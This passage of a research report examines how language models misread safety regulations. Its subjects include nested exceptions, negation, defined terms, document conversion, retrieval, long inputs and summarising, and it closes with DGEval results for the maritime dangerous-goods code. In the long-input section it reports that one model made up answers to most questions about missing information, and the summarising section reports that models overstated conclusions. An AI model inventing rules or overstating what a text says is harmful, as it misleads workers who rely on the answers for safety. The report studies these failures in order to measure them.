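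Exceptions can also have exceptions of their own. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this with an invented law on spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a licence. Those aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. The flight requirement therefore comes down to

requirement met ⇔ (hours ≥ 500 ∧ licence) ∨ (age ≥ 60 ∧ ¬orbital) ∨ (hours ≥ 1,000)

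In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 61 of 68 applicants correctly. The researchers reran the seven failed cases ten times each, and the model got all 70 wrong. One of the seven applicants was 59, with 1,000 hours of experience and no licence. The last part of the formula exempts this applicant, but the model seems to have treated the exemption for experience as if it depended on age.

All seven errors were rejections of eligible applicants. Some had a valid exemption, but one, aged 60 with 999 hours and a licence, met the ordinary requirement. Wrongly refusing an exemption from a safety rule errs on the strict side. Simpson and colleagues then prompted the model to consider each exemption independently. The wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now approved 20 ineligible applicants, and accuracy dropped from 90 to 65 percent. Under the confined-space rule, a wrongful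 approval would exempt an employer who does not qualify and remove the attendant and the retrieval line, so a prompt with the same effect would make the model more dangerous as well as less accurate.

These results call for caution because Simpson and colleagues work at Aethis, which is developing a competing rule engine, and they wrote both the invented law and the encoded rules that supplied the correct answers. The errors also didn't last. In April, the model sold under the same name got only about 1.5 percent of the spacecraft cases wrong, and GPT-5.4 had already got them all right in March. On real UK rules with alternative routes but no deep nesting, the leading models made no errors in 43 cases. Current models can probably handle most short exceptions, but a test result may stop being true of a model even if its name stays the same.

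### Negation and modifiers

A "not" can cover more words than a quick reading suggests, and a modifier can cover fewer. Both problems occur in OSHA's definition of a non-permit confined space, which "does not contain" a hazard that could kill or seriously injure someone "or, with respect to atmospheric hazards, have the potential to contain" one. The "not" covers both verbs. The words "with respect to atmospheric hazards" belong only to "have the potential to contain". The definition thus has two parts:

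non-permit space ⇔ ¬(any serious hazard present) ∧ ¬(serious atmospheric hazard possible)

If a model attaches the modifier to both verbs, it counts only air hazards and classifies the grain silo with good air as a non-permit space. If it drops the modifier, it treats any space with a possible hazard of any kind as a permit space, which is stricter than the rule.

No recent experiment seems to isolate modifier attachment in regulations. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) provides the nearest evidence. It describes a system that turns policy documents into machine-checkable rules, and lists dropped or softened qualifiers among the system's recurrent failures.

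Researchers have studied negation far more. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) recounts that GPT-3 and similar models were often insensitive to whether a sentence contained a negation. Larger models were as bad or worse until developers trained them to follow instructions. Those models are now obsolete, but the paper's own tests found a related weakness in newer ones. Their accuracy differed greatly depending on whether a negation was a prefix or the word "not", even though the meaning was the same. The confined-space rule uses both forms, as in "infeasible" and "would not contribute".

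The paper also cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun of how models handle negation in ethical decisions. Open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77 percent of the time when the prohibition used a simple negation, and 100 percent when it used a compound one. The audit did not concern regulations, so the percentages may not apply to them. But a prohibition in a safety rule has the same form, and a model that overlooks the "not" turns it into a permission. "There may be no hazardous atmosphere within the space" forbids anyone to be inside while the air is dangerous, but out of context it could be misread as saying that the air is possibly safe.

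### Chains of cross-references

To apply a cross-reference, a reader has to replace it with the content of the other clause, including all its conditions. Suppose an employer names some of its own workers as the rescue team. Paragraph (k)(2) requires them to be as proficient as ordinary entrants, as provided in paragraphs (g) and (h). Paragraph (h) requires entrants to properly use the equipment listed in (d)(4). That list includes rescue equipment needed under (d)(9), except where an outside rescue service brings its own. A model that doesn't follow the references in (k)(2) could produce a training plan that covers first aid and a practice rescue but not the equipment.

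A cross-reference can also make it hard to see which duties an exception removes. The exception in (c)(5)(i) removes the duties in "(h) through (k)" without mentioning that (k) covers rescue. A supervisor has to look up (k) to learn that the rescue duties don't apply, and a model that paraphrases the exception without looking up (k) will leave that out.

*RuleWeaver* describes models that applied each rule plausibly but did not carry the conclusion from one rule into the next. The most detailed measurements come from *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026), which gave 13 models the text of US bankruptcy laws and asked which state's rules applied to a debtor and which property those rules protected. Some protections exclude each other, and others let a debtor use an unspent allowance from another clause. No model had an F1 score above 0.63 (1 is perfect) on any task in the hardest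 set. GPT-5's score for drawing up the best overall plan fell from 0.93 in the easiest set to 0.40 in the hardest.

One part of the test isolates a single rule with several conditions. The rule has three parts and determines which law applies based on where the debtor lived in the 730 days before filing. Models trained to reason step by step were nearly perfect when the debtor had lived in one place and only slightly worse with two. Adding a fourth place lowered the F1 score of every one of these models by at least 0.145, a weakness that a few easy questions would not have revealed.

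Many of the final errors also began in earlier steps. When Servantez and colleagues supplied the correct answers to those steps, later answers usually improved, though four of the six reasoning models did worse on one calculation.

The researchers had deleted references to outside laws or replaced them with the relevant text, so the models never had to look anything up. Real regulations would probably be harder in this respect. But the 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

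Earlier results are now mainly of historical interest. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) recounts that in 2023 GPT-3 still made clear reasoning errors on SARA, a standard set of US tax cases, especially when researchers used invented statutes. A model may have seen the real tax code in training and can answer from memory instead of the text, but it can't do this with an invented statute. The confined-space rule has been public since 1993, so a model may likewise answer correctly about it without having read the supplied text well, and then fail on a site procedure it has never seen.

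### Defined terms read in their everyday sense

When a regulation defines a word, that definition replaces the ordinary meaning throughout. Under the confined-space rule, "entry" occurs when any part of a worker's body passes through the opening. In everyday speech, someone who leans into a tank to look at a gauge has not entered it. If a model used the everyday meaning, its answer to the supervisor would be that no permit is needed, even though the worker would be breathing the air in the tank.

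The term "immediately dangerous to life or health" can also mislead a model, because its definition includes delayed threats. Hydrogen fluoride gas and cadmium vapour can cause brief symptoms that pass without treatment, followed 12 to 72 hours later by a sudden and possibly fatal collapse. A model that reads "immediately" in its ordinary sense might exclude these substances.

In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) distinguish between following a definition in the prompt and noticing that one is missing. They tested the first ability with 1,244 questions that gave a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, followed the new meaning in 99.8 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Terra in 95 percent, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63 percent.

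Without the definition, even GPT-6 Astra got 36.5 percent of questions about an invented trading desk and restaurant group wrong when the source had redefined a common word. The rate was 12.7 percent for made-up words and 4.2 percent for words in their usual sense. A common word such as "entry" is harder to catch than a made-up one because it looks familiar even when its definition is missing. Explanations based on the source cut the model's overall error rate on these questions from 18.2 to 1.8 percent.

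When a model answers without the definition of a term, the answer is not strictly a misreading. For strong models, missing definitions seem to be a larger problem than misread ones, at least when the definitions are simple.

Real contracts were harder. GPT-5.6 Terra got 320 of 1,500 contract questions wrong without the definitions. Adding the definitions corrected 163 of those answers but made 83 correct ones wrong. Some contract definitions refer to other parts of the document, which may explain some of the remaining errors. Some questions were also faulty. Language models had drafted the questions and answers, and when two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both agreed with the reference answer on only 13.

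Wrong answers were hard to detect from the model's output. DeepSeek V4 Flash initially got 229 of 761 questions about the invented businesses wrong, and it repeated the same wrong answer to 93 of them in all ten further attempts. For redefined common words, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Asking the model to explain the term first raised accuracy only from 69.9 to 70.8 percent, while giving it the source definition raised accuracy to 96.6 percent.

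Drug labelling attaches exact numbers to defined terms. Vanderbilt Health explains that under European guidance a "rare" side effect affects up to 1 person in 1,000 and a "common" one up to 1 in 10. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (*JAMA Network Open*), Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) tested how chatbots interpret such words. In March 2025 they asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet simulated patients' questions about ten probability terms, varying how serious the illness was and whether the patient sounded anxious.

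In the first experiment, the models could answer as they liked. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini gave no number in about 93 percent of cases, Grok in 76 percent and Claude in 31 percent. The models were less likely to give a number when the wording was anxious or the illness was serious. In the second experiment, they had to give a single probability. The table shows the results for mild conditions and calm questions, next to an average of earlier studies of people.

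| Word | European guidance | People's average | Models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01 to 0.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Uncommon | 0.1 to 1% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| Common | 1 to 10% | 58.7% | 36.2% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% |

The models read "rare" as a figure about 40 times the top of the official range. Their readings of "common" ranged from 16.5 percent for Claude to 65.5 percent for Gemini, all above the official maximum of 10 percent. Only their readings of "very common" fell within the official range, which has no upper limit.

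The models made roughly the same error as people. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, who estimated the risk of a "common" side effect at 34.2 percent on average when they saw the word and 8.1 percent when they saw the number. The chatbot study's published method does not mention giving the models the European definitions, so the results show which meaning a model uses by default, not whether it can follow a definition it is given. All four models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with current ones.

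A patient who overestimates the risk of a side effect may stop taking a useful medicine. A model writing the text can cause the opposite error if it describes a 4 percent risk as "rare", because a doctor who knows the guidance will take the risk to be at most 0.1 percent. Both errors are also possible when a site procedure gives "rare" a numerical meaning in its risk assessments.

### When the text has more than one reading

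Reading "all" as "any" in the confined-space exception is a misreading, because the word "and" rules it out. Other wording is ambiguous. Condition E requires the employer to make the data available to each employee who enters "or to that employee's authorized representative", but it does not specify who chooses between them. An employer could take it as permission to show the data only to the representative, while a worker could argue that the choice belongs to the employee. A model that adopts either reading has not misread the text, but it would be wrong to present that reading as settled without mentioning the other.

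OSHA addresses some of these doubts in its *Standard Interpretations*, which include a 2014 letter on centralized monitoring of permit spaces, indexed under (c)(5) among other paragraphs, and a 2011 letter on retrieval lines tied to rescuers. Other wording is deliberately vague. Rescuers must be able to respond in a "timely" manner, and according to a note, what is timely depends on the hazards of each entry. A model that answered "within four minutes" would give a precise limit that the rule does not contain.

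The main tests of statutory reasoning cannot show whether models point out such doubts. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) reports that SARA's creators edited its nine sections of tax law to make them unambiguous. Servantez and colleagues excluded provisions with subjective standards such as "reasonably necessary". Both choices make marking reliable, but mentioning a second reading does not improve a model's score.

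Ambiguity can also distort the measured error rates. For *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, one of the two authors answered 27 of the test's questions from the sources without seeing the stored answers. A later review found that 14 questions were invalid or had too little support in the source, and that three were borderline. The sample deliberately included many disputed questions, so the share of flawed questions in the whole test is probably lower. Still, some answers counted as errors may have been defensible readings. The three experts behind DetailBench did not fully agree on the details either.

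Wu and Xiao did not test whether models ask for clarification or decline to answer. The chatbots in the drug study often declined to give a number, but that alone does not tell a patient that "rare" has both an official and an everyday meaning. There seems to be no published test of whether models flag ambiguity in safety regulations. Researchers could build one from OSHA's letters by giving a model the wording that prompted a letter, without the letter, and counting how often it reports that the text leaves the question open. They would need letters issued after the model's training, because otherwise the model might repeat OSHA's answer from memory.

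## Where the meaning is lost in processing

A published regulation usually passes through several processing steps before a model answers a question about it. Each step can remove or change wording that the rule depends on, and later steps can rarely restore it.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What can vanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | PDF or word-processor file | Plain text | Indentation, footnotes, superscripts, strikethrough, table structure |
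| Splitting | The whole text | Short passages | Links to definitions, exceptions and amendments |
| Retrieval | The question and all the passages | The few passages that match best | Clauses worded differently from the question |
| Answering | The question and the chosen passages | An answer | Details in long inputs, values that differ from what the model learned |
| Summarising | A rule or several passages | A shorter version | Conditions and limits on scope |

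### Conversion from PDF

A PDF mainly records where each character sits on the page. Conversion software has to work out from these positions which lines form a list and which numbers belong to a table column. In some regulatory documents, the position of the text has legal meaning.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes non-binding model technical specifications, which reactor owners adapt into the binding specifications in their licences. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications*, in the 2021 edition for Westinghouse plants, set out what operators must do when a plant no longer meets a condition for safe operation. The words AND and OR connect the required actions, and indentation and numbering show how the actions nest. One example, which omits the details of each action, has three alternatives at the left margin: A.1 (trip), A.2 and A.3 (align). An indented AND joins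 the two parts of A.2, which are A.2.1 (verify) and A.2.2. An OR, indented one step further, splits A.2.2 into a choice between A.2.2.1 (reduce) and A.2.2.2 (perform).

Operators who choose A.2 therefore have to verify and also either reduce or perform. With T for trip, V for verify, R for reduce, P for perform and L for align,

requirement met ⇔ T ∨ (V ∧ (R ∨ P)) ∨ L

If conversion removes the indentation and the numbers, the text becomes "trip or verify and reduce or perform or align". A reader can then group the words in two other ways:

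- "and" first: T ∨ (V ∧ R) ∨ P ∨ L
- "or" first: (T ∨ V) ∧ (R ∨ P ∨ L)

| What the operators do | NRC's meaning | "And" first | "Or" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip only | enough | enough | not enough |
| Verify and perform | enough | enough | enough |
| Perform only | not enough | enough | not enough |
| Align only | enough | enough | not enough |

Logicians and programmers normally group "and" first, so a model may well do the same. Under that reading, the operators could stop after the "perform" step without verifying anything. Grouping "or" first would be stricter than the NRC intends, because a trip alone would no longer be enough.

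A plain-text copy of NRC's *Logical Connectors*, a section of a certificate of compliance, has lost some of its indentation. The inner OR has moved to the left margin, although the explanation below it still refers to its "indented position". The action numbers survived, so a careful reader can work out the nesting from A.2.2.1 and A.2.2.2. A paraphrase that also dropped the numbers would remove this last clue. There seem to be no published measurements of how often models misread instructions that have lost their indentation.

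Losing footnotes can change the meaning just as much. The NRC's specifications define six operating modes in a table with columns for reactivity, power and temperature. For refuelling, all three columns contain "NA", and only a footnote defines the mode: at least one of the bolts that close the reactor vessel is not fully tensioned. For cold shutdown, another footnote requires all the bolts to be fully tensioned. Without the footnotes, a cold reactor with a loosened bolt appears to be in cold shutdown, and a reader could look up the requirements for the wrong mode.

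Strikethrough can reverse the meaning of a text. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026) describes state bills from Idaho and New Jersey that underline new wording and strike through deleted wording. If a converter keeps the text but drops these lines, the old and new law run together. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in a contract that had replaced a 90-day deadline with a 60-day one. The converted text read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days", and the model attributed the confusion to the contract's drafters.

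Sun and colleagues tested ten conversion systems on documents from 12 industries. Where colour, strikethrough or similar styling carried meaning, the converted text was about 83 percent accurate, but only about 53 percent of the answers based on it were correct. A buyer who compares converters by character accuracy would miss much of this problem.

Processing often removes colour too. In *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) asked a model to list the requirements marked in red or with a highlighter in 76 real policy documents. The F1 score was 0.69 with their own converter, which keeps the marks, 0.15 with Docling, a mainstream converter, and 0.075 with plain text. All six models they tried, including GPT-5.6, showed a similar gap, so a better model did not make up for the loss.

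The low scores partly reflect the task, because nobody can reliably list marked requirements without seeing the marks. They do not show that the models misstated the requirements. Zhao and colleagues also argue that a model without the marks starts guessing. This fits the Docling results, where the model wrongly listed about four times as many unmarked requirements as it did with the marks, but not the plain-text results, where it wrongly listed fewer.

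Losing colour probably matters more for site procedures than for regulations, which rarely use it. Zhao and colleagues scanned roughly 6,500 policy documents and found deliberate red text or highlighting in nearly a third of them, and on an obligation in about a tenth. They also found that their own converter had been dropping footnotes and, in files with tracked changes, the revised wording that was in force.

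A converter can also lose a whole line without leaving a gap. In *How Do Document Parsers Break?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) added small marks to page images. A thin mark across a line of text could make the converter skip the line and join the text before and after it. With one converter, marks that disrupted the page structure in this way covered about 0.1 percent of the page but reduced correct answers from 63.5 to 56.2 percent. Erasing an equally small area elsewhere reduced them only to 63.1 percent. If the missing line contains an exception, the remaining text can look like an unconditional rule.

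Processing a table can obscure which values belong together. *Document Retrieval-Aware Chunking (D-RAC)* (2026) includes a prompt for turning tables into sentences. In its insurance example, a 16-year policy has an 8-year payment term and a 20-year policy has a 10-year term. The prompt forbids joining such rows with "or", because "16 or 20 years" would merge two distinct options. The same mistake in a table of pressure limits could obscure which limit applies to each type of tank.

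Conversion has improved with newer models. On the tables in Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-4o scored 37 out of 100 and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63. The most recent comparison, *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), scored systems on 4,317 pages and deducted more for errors that could mislead a reader. The best dedicated converter scored 90.1 out of 100, and the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 85.7. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, whose own product came first.

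On one page from that benchmark, a converter invented a table of percentages. An older measure still gave its output 98.6, the same score as an accurate conversion. Doulcet and colleagues gave the output with the invented table 58.7 and the accurate one 100. Their pages, like those in the other measurements, come from general business and government documents, so nobody knows how often converters damage safety regulations.

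### Splitting and retrieval

After conversion, software cuts the text into passages, often of a fixed maximum length. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) used passages of 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. The confined-space exception with its six conditions is considerably longer, so a 500-character passage that says an employer "need not comply" would contain only the first condition or two, and the others would be in separate passages. *RegGuard* (2026), which concerns pharmaceutical regulation, criticizes fixed-length splitting for the same reason.

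The search program then compares the question with every passage. A keyword search scores the words they share, and usually gives rare words more weight. A semantic search turns the question and each passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that represent meaning. For a question q and a passage p, it typically computes

similarity = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

The similarity score is close to 1 when the vectors for two texts point in nearly the same direction. It measures how alike the texts are, but not whether one clause controls how another applies.

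Suppose a supervisor asks, "Does the tank still need a permit while the fan is running?" The answer depends on the note that forced air ventilation "does not constitute elimination of the hazards". The note shares no important word with the question, so a keyword search has nothing to match. A semantic search may connect "fan" with "ventilation", but a passage about permits for tanks can still score higher. If the program gives the model only the top five passages and the note ranks sixth, the model answers without it.

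Definitions and amendments can be even harder to find. A question about leaning into a tank to read a gauge has little in common with a definition of "entry" that refers to parts of the body and an opening. An amendment may be only an instruction to replace "90" with "60" in paragraph 4.2, with no mention of the paragraph's subject.

*GraphCompliance* (2025) gives a similar explanation for regulations in general. A provision may take its scope from a parent clause, or depend on a definition or exception that does not resemble the question. *RAGSmith* (2025) uses the example of a manual that describes a safety override in section 2.3 and its exceptions in Appendix B.

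*Think Inside the Chunk* (2026) describes a system for UN Regulation No. 152, on automatic emergency braking in cars, that adds to each passage the paragraphs and tables it refers to. The system stops after 50 linked items because a heavily cross-referenced regulation could otherwise add far too much text, so it would still leave out a governing clause beyond that cutoff.

These works explain the problem in regulatory text but do not show how common it is. The clearest measurement comes from Reuter and colleagues, who searched 362 non-disclosure agreements that are nearly identical apart from details such as names and dates. More than 95 percent of the passages returned came from the wrong agreement. Part of this may be unavoidable, since a short agreement can supply only a few passages and a search that returns many has to take the rest from other agreements. Still, successive editions of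 a safety standard are also nearly identical, and OSHA's two confined-space rules share much of their vocabulary, so a search could easily return a correct-looking clause from the wrong edition or rule.

A larger model cannot use a passage it never received. It might detect that something is missing and search again, but probably not reliably, since even GPT-6 Astra often answered wrongly in Wu and Xiao's tests when a word had been redefined and its new definition was missing.

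### Long inputs

Developers can avoid many search failures by giving the model whole documents, but models tend to become less accurate as the input grows. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested whether this happens only because models fail to find the relevant text, by inserting unrelated essays between the evidence and the question. In some cases, two small models solved the short version of a problem but failed the long one, even though they could still reproduce the evidence. So a model that quotes a clause accurately may still misapply it.

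In the largest recent measurement, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 models with published weights on synthetic documents with known answers. Among the 26 models that could handle both lengths, accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Among the 11 models also tested at 200,000 tokens, accuracy fell by an average of 23.9 points between the shortest length and 200,000 tokens. The table shows five of these 11 models.

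| Model | Accuracy at 32,000 tokens | At 128,000 | At 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 90.2% | 79.9% | 69.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% |

GLM 4.7 lost only about 3 points up to 128,000 tokens but another 26 beyond that, so a good result at one length does not guarantee one at a greater length. GLM 4.6 made up answers to 72 percent of the questions about missing information at 200,000 tokens, compared with 7 percent at 32,000. A similar failure in a compliance system could produce an invented rule.

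Length explains only part of the decline. Some of Roig's questions require information from several documents, and these get harder when there are more documents to combine. As the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, one large Qwen3 model's score fell from 93 to 61 percent on these questions, but only from 93 to 82 percent on questions about a single document. A user who asks for one limit in one regulation may therefore see a smaller decline than one who asks for every requirement that applies to a plant.

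Newer models still perform worse on long inputs. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Performance declined significantly with length in both abilities it examined, learning patterns and keeping track of changes. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens, as did Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers. Even moderate lengths can reduce accuracy. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), average accuracy was typically lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000, although the evidence was always present.

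All three models in *General Decision Models* did worst when the supporting sentence was near the middle of the input. A regulation's exceptions can easily end up there, especially when a system gives the model several documents at once.

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports a much larger effect for one model, MiMo-v2-Flash. In a 64,000-token context, its accuracy was 96 percent when the task came at the end and 8 percent when it came in the middle. Users normally put their question at the end, so this result may have little bearing on ordinary compliance questions. It is more relevant when the instructions are inside a long document.

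None of these tests used regulations. The closest regulatory evidence is from Liu and colleagues, whose 7B model had a higher detail error rate on longer inputs, which is consistent with the test results.

Larger models are not consistently more resistant. Llama 3.1 405B lost 26 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens in Roig's test, while Qwen3 Next, which uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, lost 6. Training for better reasoning may not help either. *LEAPS* found that models often did worse than their base versions after the later stages of training, which aim partly to improve reasoning. That finding does not show whether a model would do better on a particular question if it reasoned for longer.

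### When the text conflicts with what the model learned

A model may have the right clause in a short input and still give a value it learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict, and a changed safety limit can cause all of them. Suppose a new edition of a standard lowers a pressure limit from 75 to 70 MPa. If the model learned the old figure, the new text contradicts its memory. If the search returns both editions, two passages contradict each other. If the training data included both editions, the model's memory is inconsistent. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), contradictions in the training data can make a model uncertain and unstable.

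Telling a model to prefer the newest edition would not always help, because OSHA may enforce an older one. The model could then replace the binding limit with one from a later edition.

A model can also replace a less common value with a more common one. The federal minimum of 19.5 percent oxygen appears in many documents about confined spaces. If a site procedure requires 20 percent, a model trained on thousands of instances of the federal figure may still assign that figure a higher probability.

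Researchers disagree about how often models rely on what they learned in training instead of the text they are given. *Task Matters* (2025) states that this happens often, but finds that the effect depends on the task. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single supplied source in about 94 to 100 percent of cases. These findings are compatible, because copying a fact from one passage is easier than combining the passage with background knowledge. Many compliance judgments require the harder task.

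More capable models seem to follow the supplied text better, at least in simple cases. In Wu and Xiao's test of redefined words, GPT-6 Astra used the supplied meaning far more reliably than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An outdated pressure limit creates a similar conflict between text and memory, but it may be harder to notice because the old and new figures both look plausible.

The question can also be a source of conflict. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, copied the hydrogen plant's operating pressure from the question and gave it as the limit. Its input also contained the correct limit, so outdated training data need not have contributed to the error.

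No published test seems to examine how models handle superseded editions of safety regulations. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) describes a method, developed for computer code, that researchers could adapt. They would first ask a model for a regulatory limit without showing it the rule, then supply a version of the rule with a different limit and ask again. The second answer would show whether the model used the text, its memory or neither. Including another figure in the question would show whether the model copies numbers from the question.

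### Summarising

When a model summarizes a regulation, the easiest words to cut are often the qualifiers. The confined-space exception might become "Employers can skip the permit procedure if fans keep the air safe." This reads well, but it omits the requirements that bad air be the only hazard and that the employer have records to prove it. Without them, the summary covers far more spaces than the actual exception does.

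The best numerical evidence concerns scientific texts rather than regulations. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most models stated conclusions more broadly than the original texts did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones.

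Scientific conclusions differ from legal duties, so the percentages may not carry over to regulations, but the mechanism is similar. A finding about one group of patients becomes a finding about patients in general, much as a rule for stationary hydrogen storage can become a rule for all hydrogen storage. *Executable Governance for AI* reports that qualifiers were also dropped from policy documents, though it gives no comparable rate for summaries.

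The loss can build up when a system summarises a long document in parts and then summarises the summaries. If each round independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping a particular condition, the condition has only about a 73 percent chance of surviving three rounds. A model that answers from the final summary cannot recover a condition that was dropped.

A good test on safety regulations would also need summaries written by people. People drop conditions too, as OSHA's enforcement directive does with the confined-space exception. Without human summaries to compare with the model's, researchers could not tell how much of the loss comes from the model and how much from summarising itself.

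## Tests on dangerous-goods rules and other safety regulations

Conversion, retrieval and summarising can damage a rule only if a system has its text. Many people instead ask a chatbot about a rule and rely on what it learned in training. Tests of language models also differ in whether the model has the text. In a closed-book test, the model gets only the question, so a wrong answer is a recall error or an invention. In an open-book test, the model also gets the text or can search it, so a wrong answer may be a misreading. DetailBench is open-book, but many tests on other safety rules are closed-book, including DGEval, a detailed test on the transport of dangerous goods by sea.

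### The maritime dangerous-goods code

The International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code is binding on most of the world's shipping. Its hundreds of pages include a list of more than 3,000 entries, each with a substance's four-digit UN number, official shipping name, and codes for how to pack, label and carry it. The International Maritime Organization revises the Code every two years. DGEval uses Amendment 42-24, which became mandatory on 1 January 2026.

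Stowage rules determine where on a ship a substance may travel. Its category in the list allows it on deck, below deck or both, and further codes may require the crew to keep it away from living quarters or sources of heat. Segregation rules require the shipper and crew to separate goods that could react dangerously with each other in a leak or fire. Depending on the goods, the rules require a minimum distance, other cargo or a bulkhead between them.

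Working out the segregation for one container requires combining the hazard class, any secondary hazards and the codes in another column, then checking for exceptions elsewhere in the Code. If a packer puts incompatible goods in the same container, the danger lasts through loading, the voyage and unloading, and a crew at sea can do little about it.

### How DGEval works

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026) built the test from the list and from the online courses of NCB Hazcheck, a company that trains people who handle dangerous goods. The test has 1,678 questions in four parts.

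| Part | Task | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer a course question from the same options that trainees see | 520 |
| Open questions | Answer a course question without options | 360 |
| List lookup | Give a value from the list, such as the shipping name of UN 0004 | 485 |
| Naming the section | Say which section of the Code holds the answer | 313 |

In April and May 2026, the researchers ran 13 models without web search. Six were commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and six were open models that anyone can download. The thirteenth, LLaMarine, had extra training on maritime rules. Several models have settings for how much they reason before answering, so the researchers tested 35 configurations.

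Some questions have several correct answers. If a question has n correct answers and the model gives m answers, k of them correct, it scores k/max(n, m). For example, a model that names both of a substance's secondary hazards but adds a false third one scores 2/3.

Two of the company's experts rated each course topic from 1 to 10 by how dangerous errors in it are, and topics with higher ratings count for more in the score. General provisions got 4, stowage 9 and segregation inside a container 10. This is a step towards a consequence-weighted score, which would weight each error by the harm it could do. But the weights apply to whole topics, so a model loses as many points for needlessly separating two harmless cargoes as for putting two reactive ones together.

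The weights for the list lookups are harder to defend. UN numbers and shipping names make up half of the lookup score. The four fields for stowage and segregation make up only about 9 percent, so a model could get all of them wrong and still score about 91 percent.

### Reconstructing the human score

For comparison, Thomas and colleagues used trainees' results on the multiple-choice questions. The raw average was 88.4 percent, but this is too high because the platform allows unlimited attempts and doesn't record scores below the pass mark of 75 percent. Counting only first recorded attempts lowered the average to 87.7 percent, though some of these may have been retakes after unrecorded failures.

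The researchers then estimated the missing scores. They set aside the 11.1 percent of passing trainees who had perfect scores, fitted a curve to the other passing scores, and extended it below 75 percent. The curve is a beta distribution, which describes values between 0 and 1. Its parameters are 8.91 and 1.93, so its mean is 8.91/(8.91 + 1.93), or 82.2 percent. The fit implies that about 21.4 percent of all trainees failed. The perfect scorers are then 0.111 × 0.786, or 8.7 percent of everyone, and the overall average is

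0.087 × 100% + 0.913 × 82.2% ≈ 83.7%

This agrees with the published 83.8 percent apart from rounding.

More than a fifth of the scores behind this average are therefore estimates. Thomas and colleagues call the average approximate and treat it as an upper bound because trainees take each test straight after the lesson. The trainees range from newcomers to experienced staff. The comparison with the models also seems uneven, because the models' scores give dangerous topics more weight and the description of the human average mentions no such weighting.

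### Main results

The table shows each commercial model at its highest reasoning setting, together with three of the open models.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open questions | List lookup | Naming the section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.8% | 86.0% | 89.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.7% | 79.2% | 82.7% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 79.0% | 72.8% | 73.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.1% | 66.5% | 46.4% | 12.6% |
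| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.5% | 62.1% | 74.2% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1% | 78.8% | 83.7% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.2% | 44.1% | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.3% | 39.2% | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| LLaMarine | 35.7% | 40.7% | 20.0% | 3.4% |
| Average of all 35 configurations | 65.7% | 59.1% | 54.9% | 14.2% |

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 beat the human estimate on multiple choice, and GPT-5.5 did so only when it reasoned first. Without reasoning, it scored 71.9 percent, below the pass mark. LLaMarine's maritime training seems to have helped little, since the model did about as well as an ordinary Llama model of the same size.

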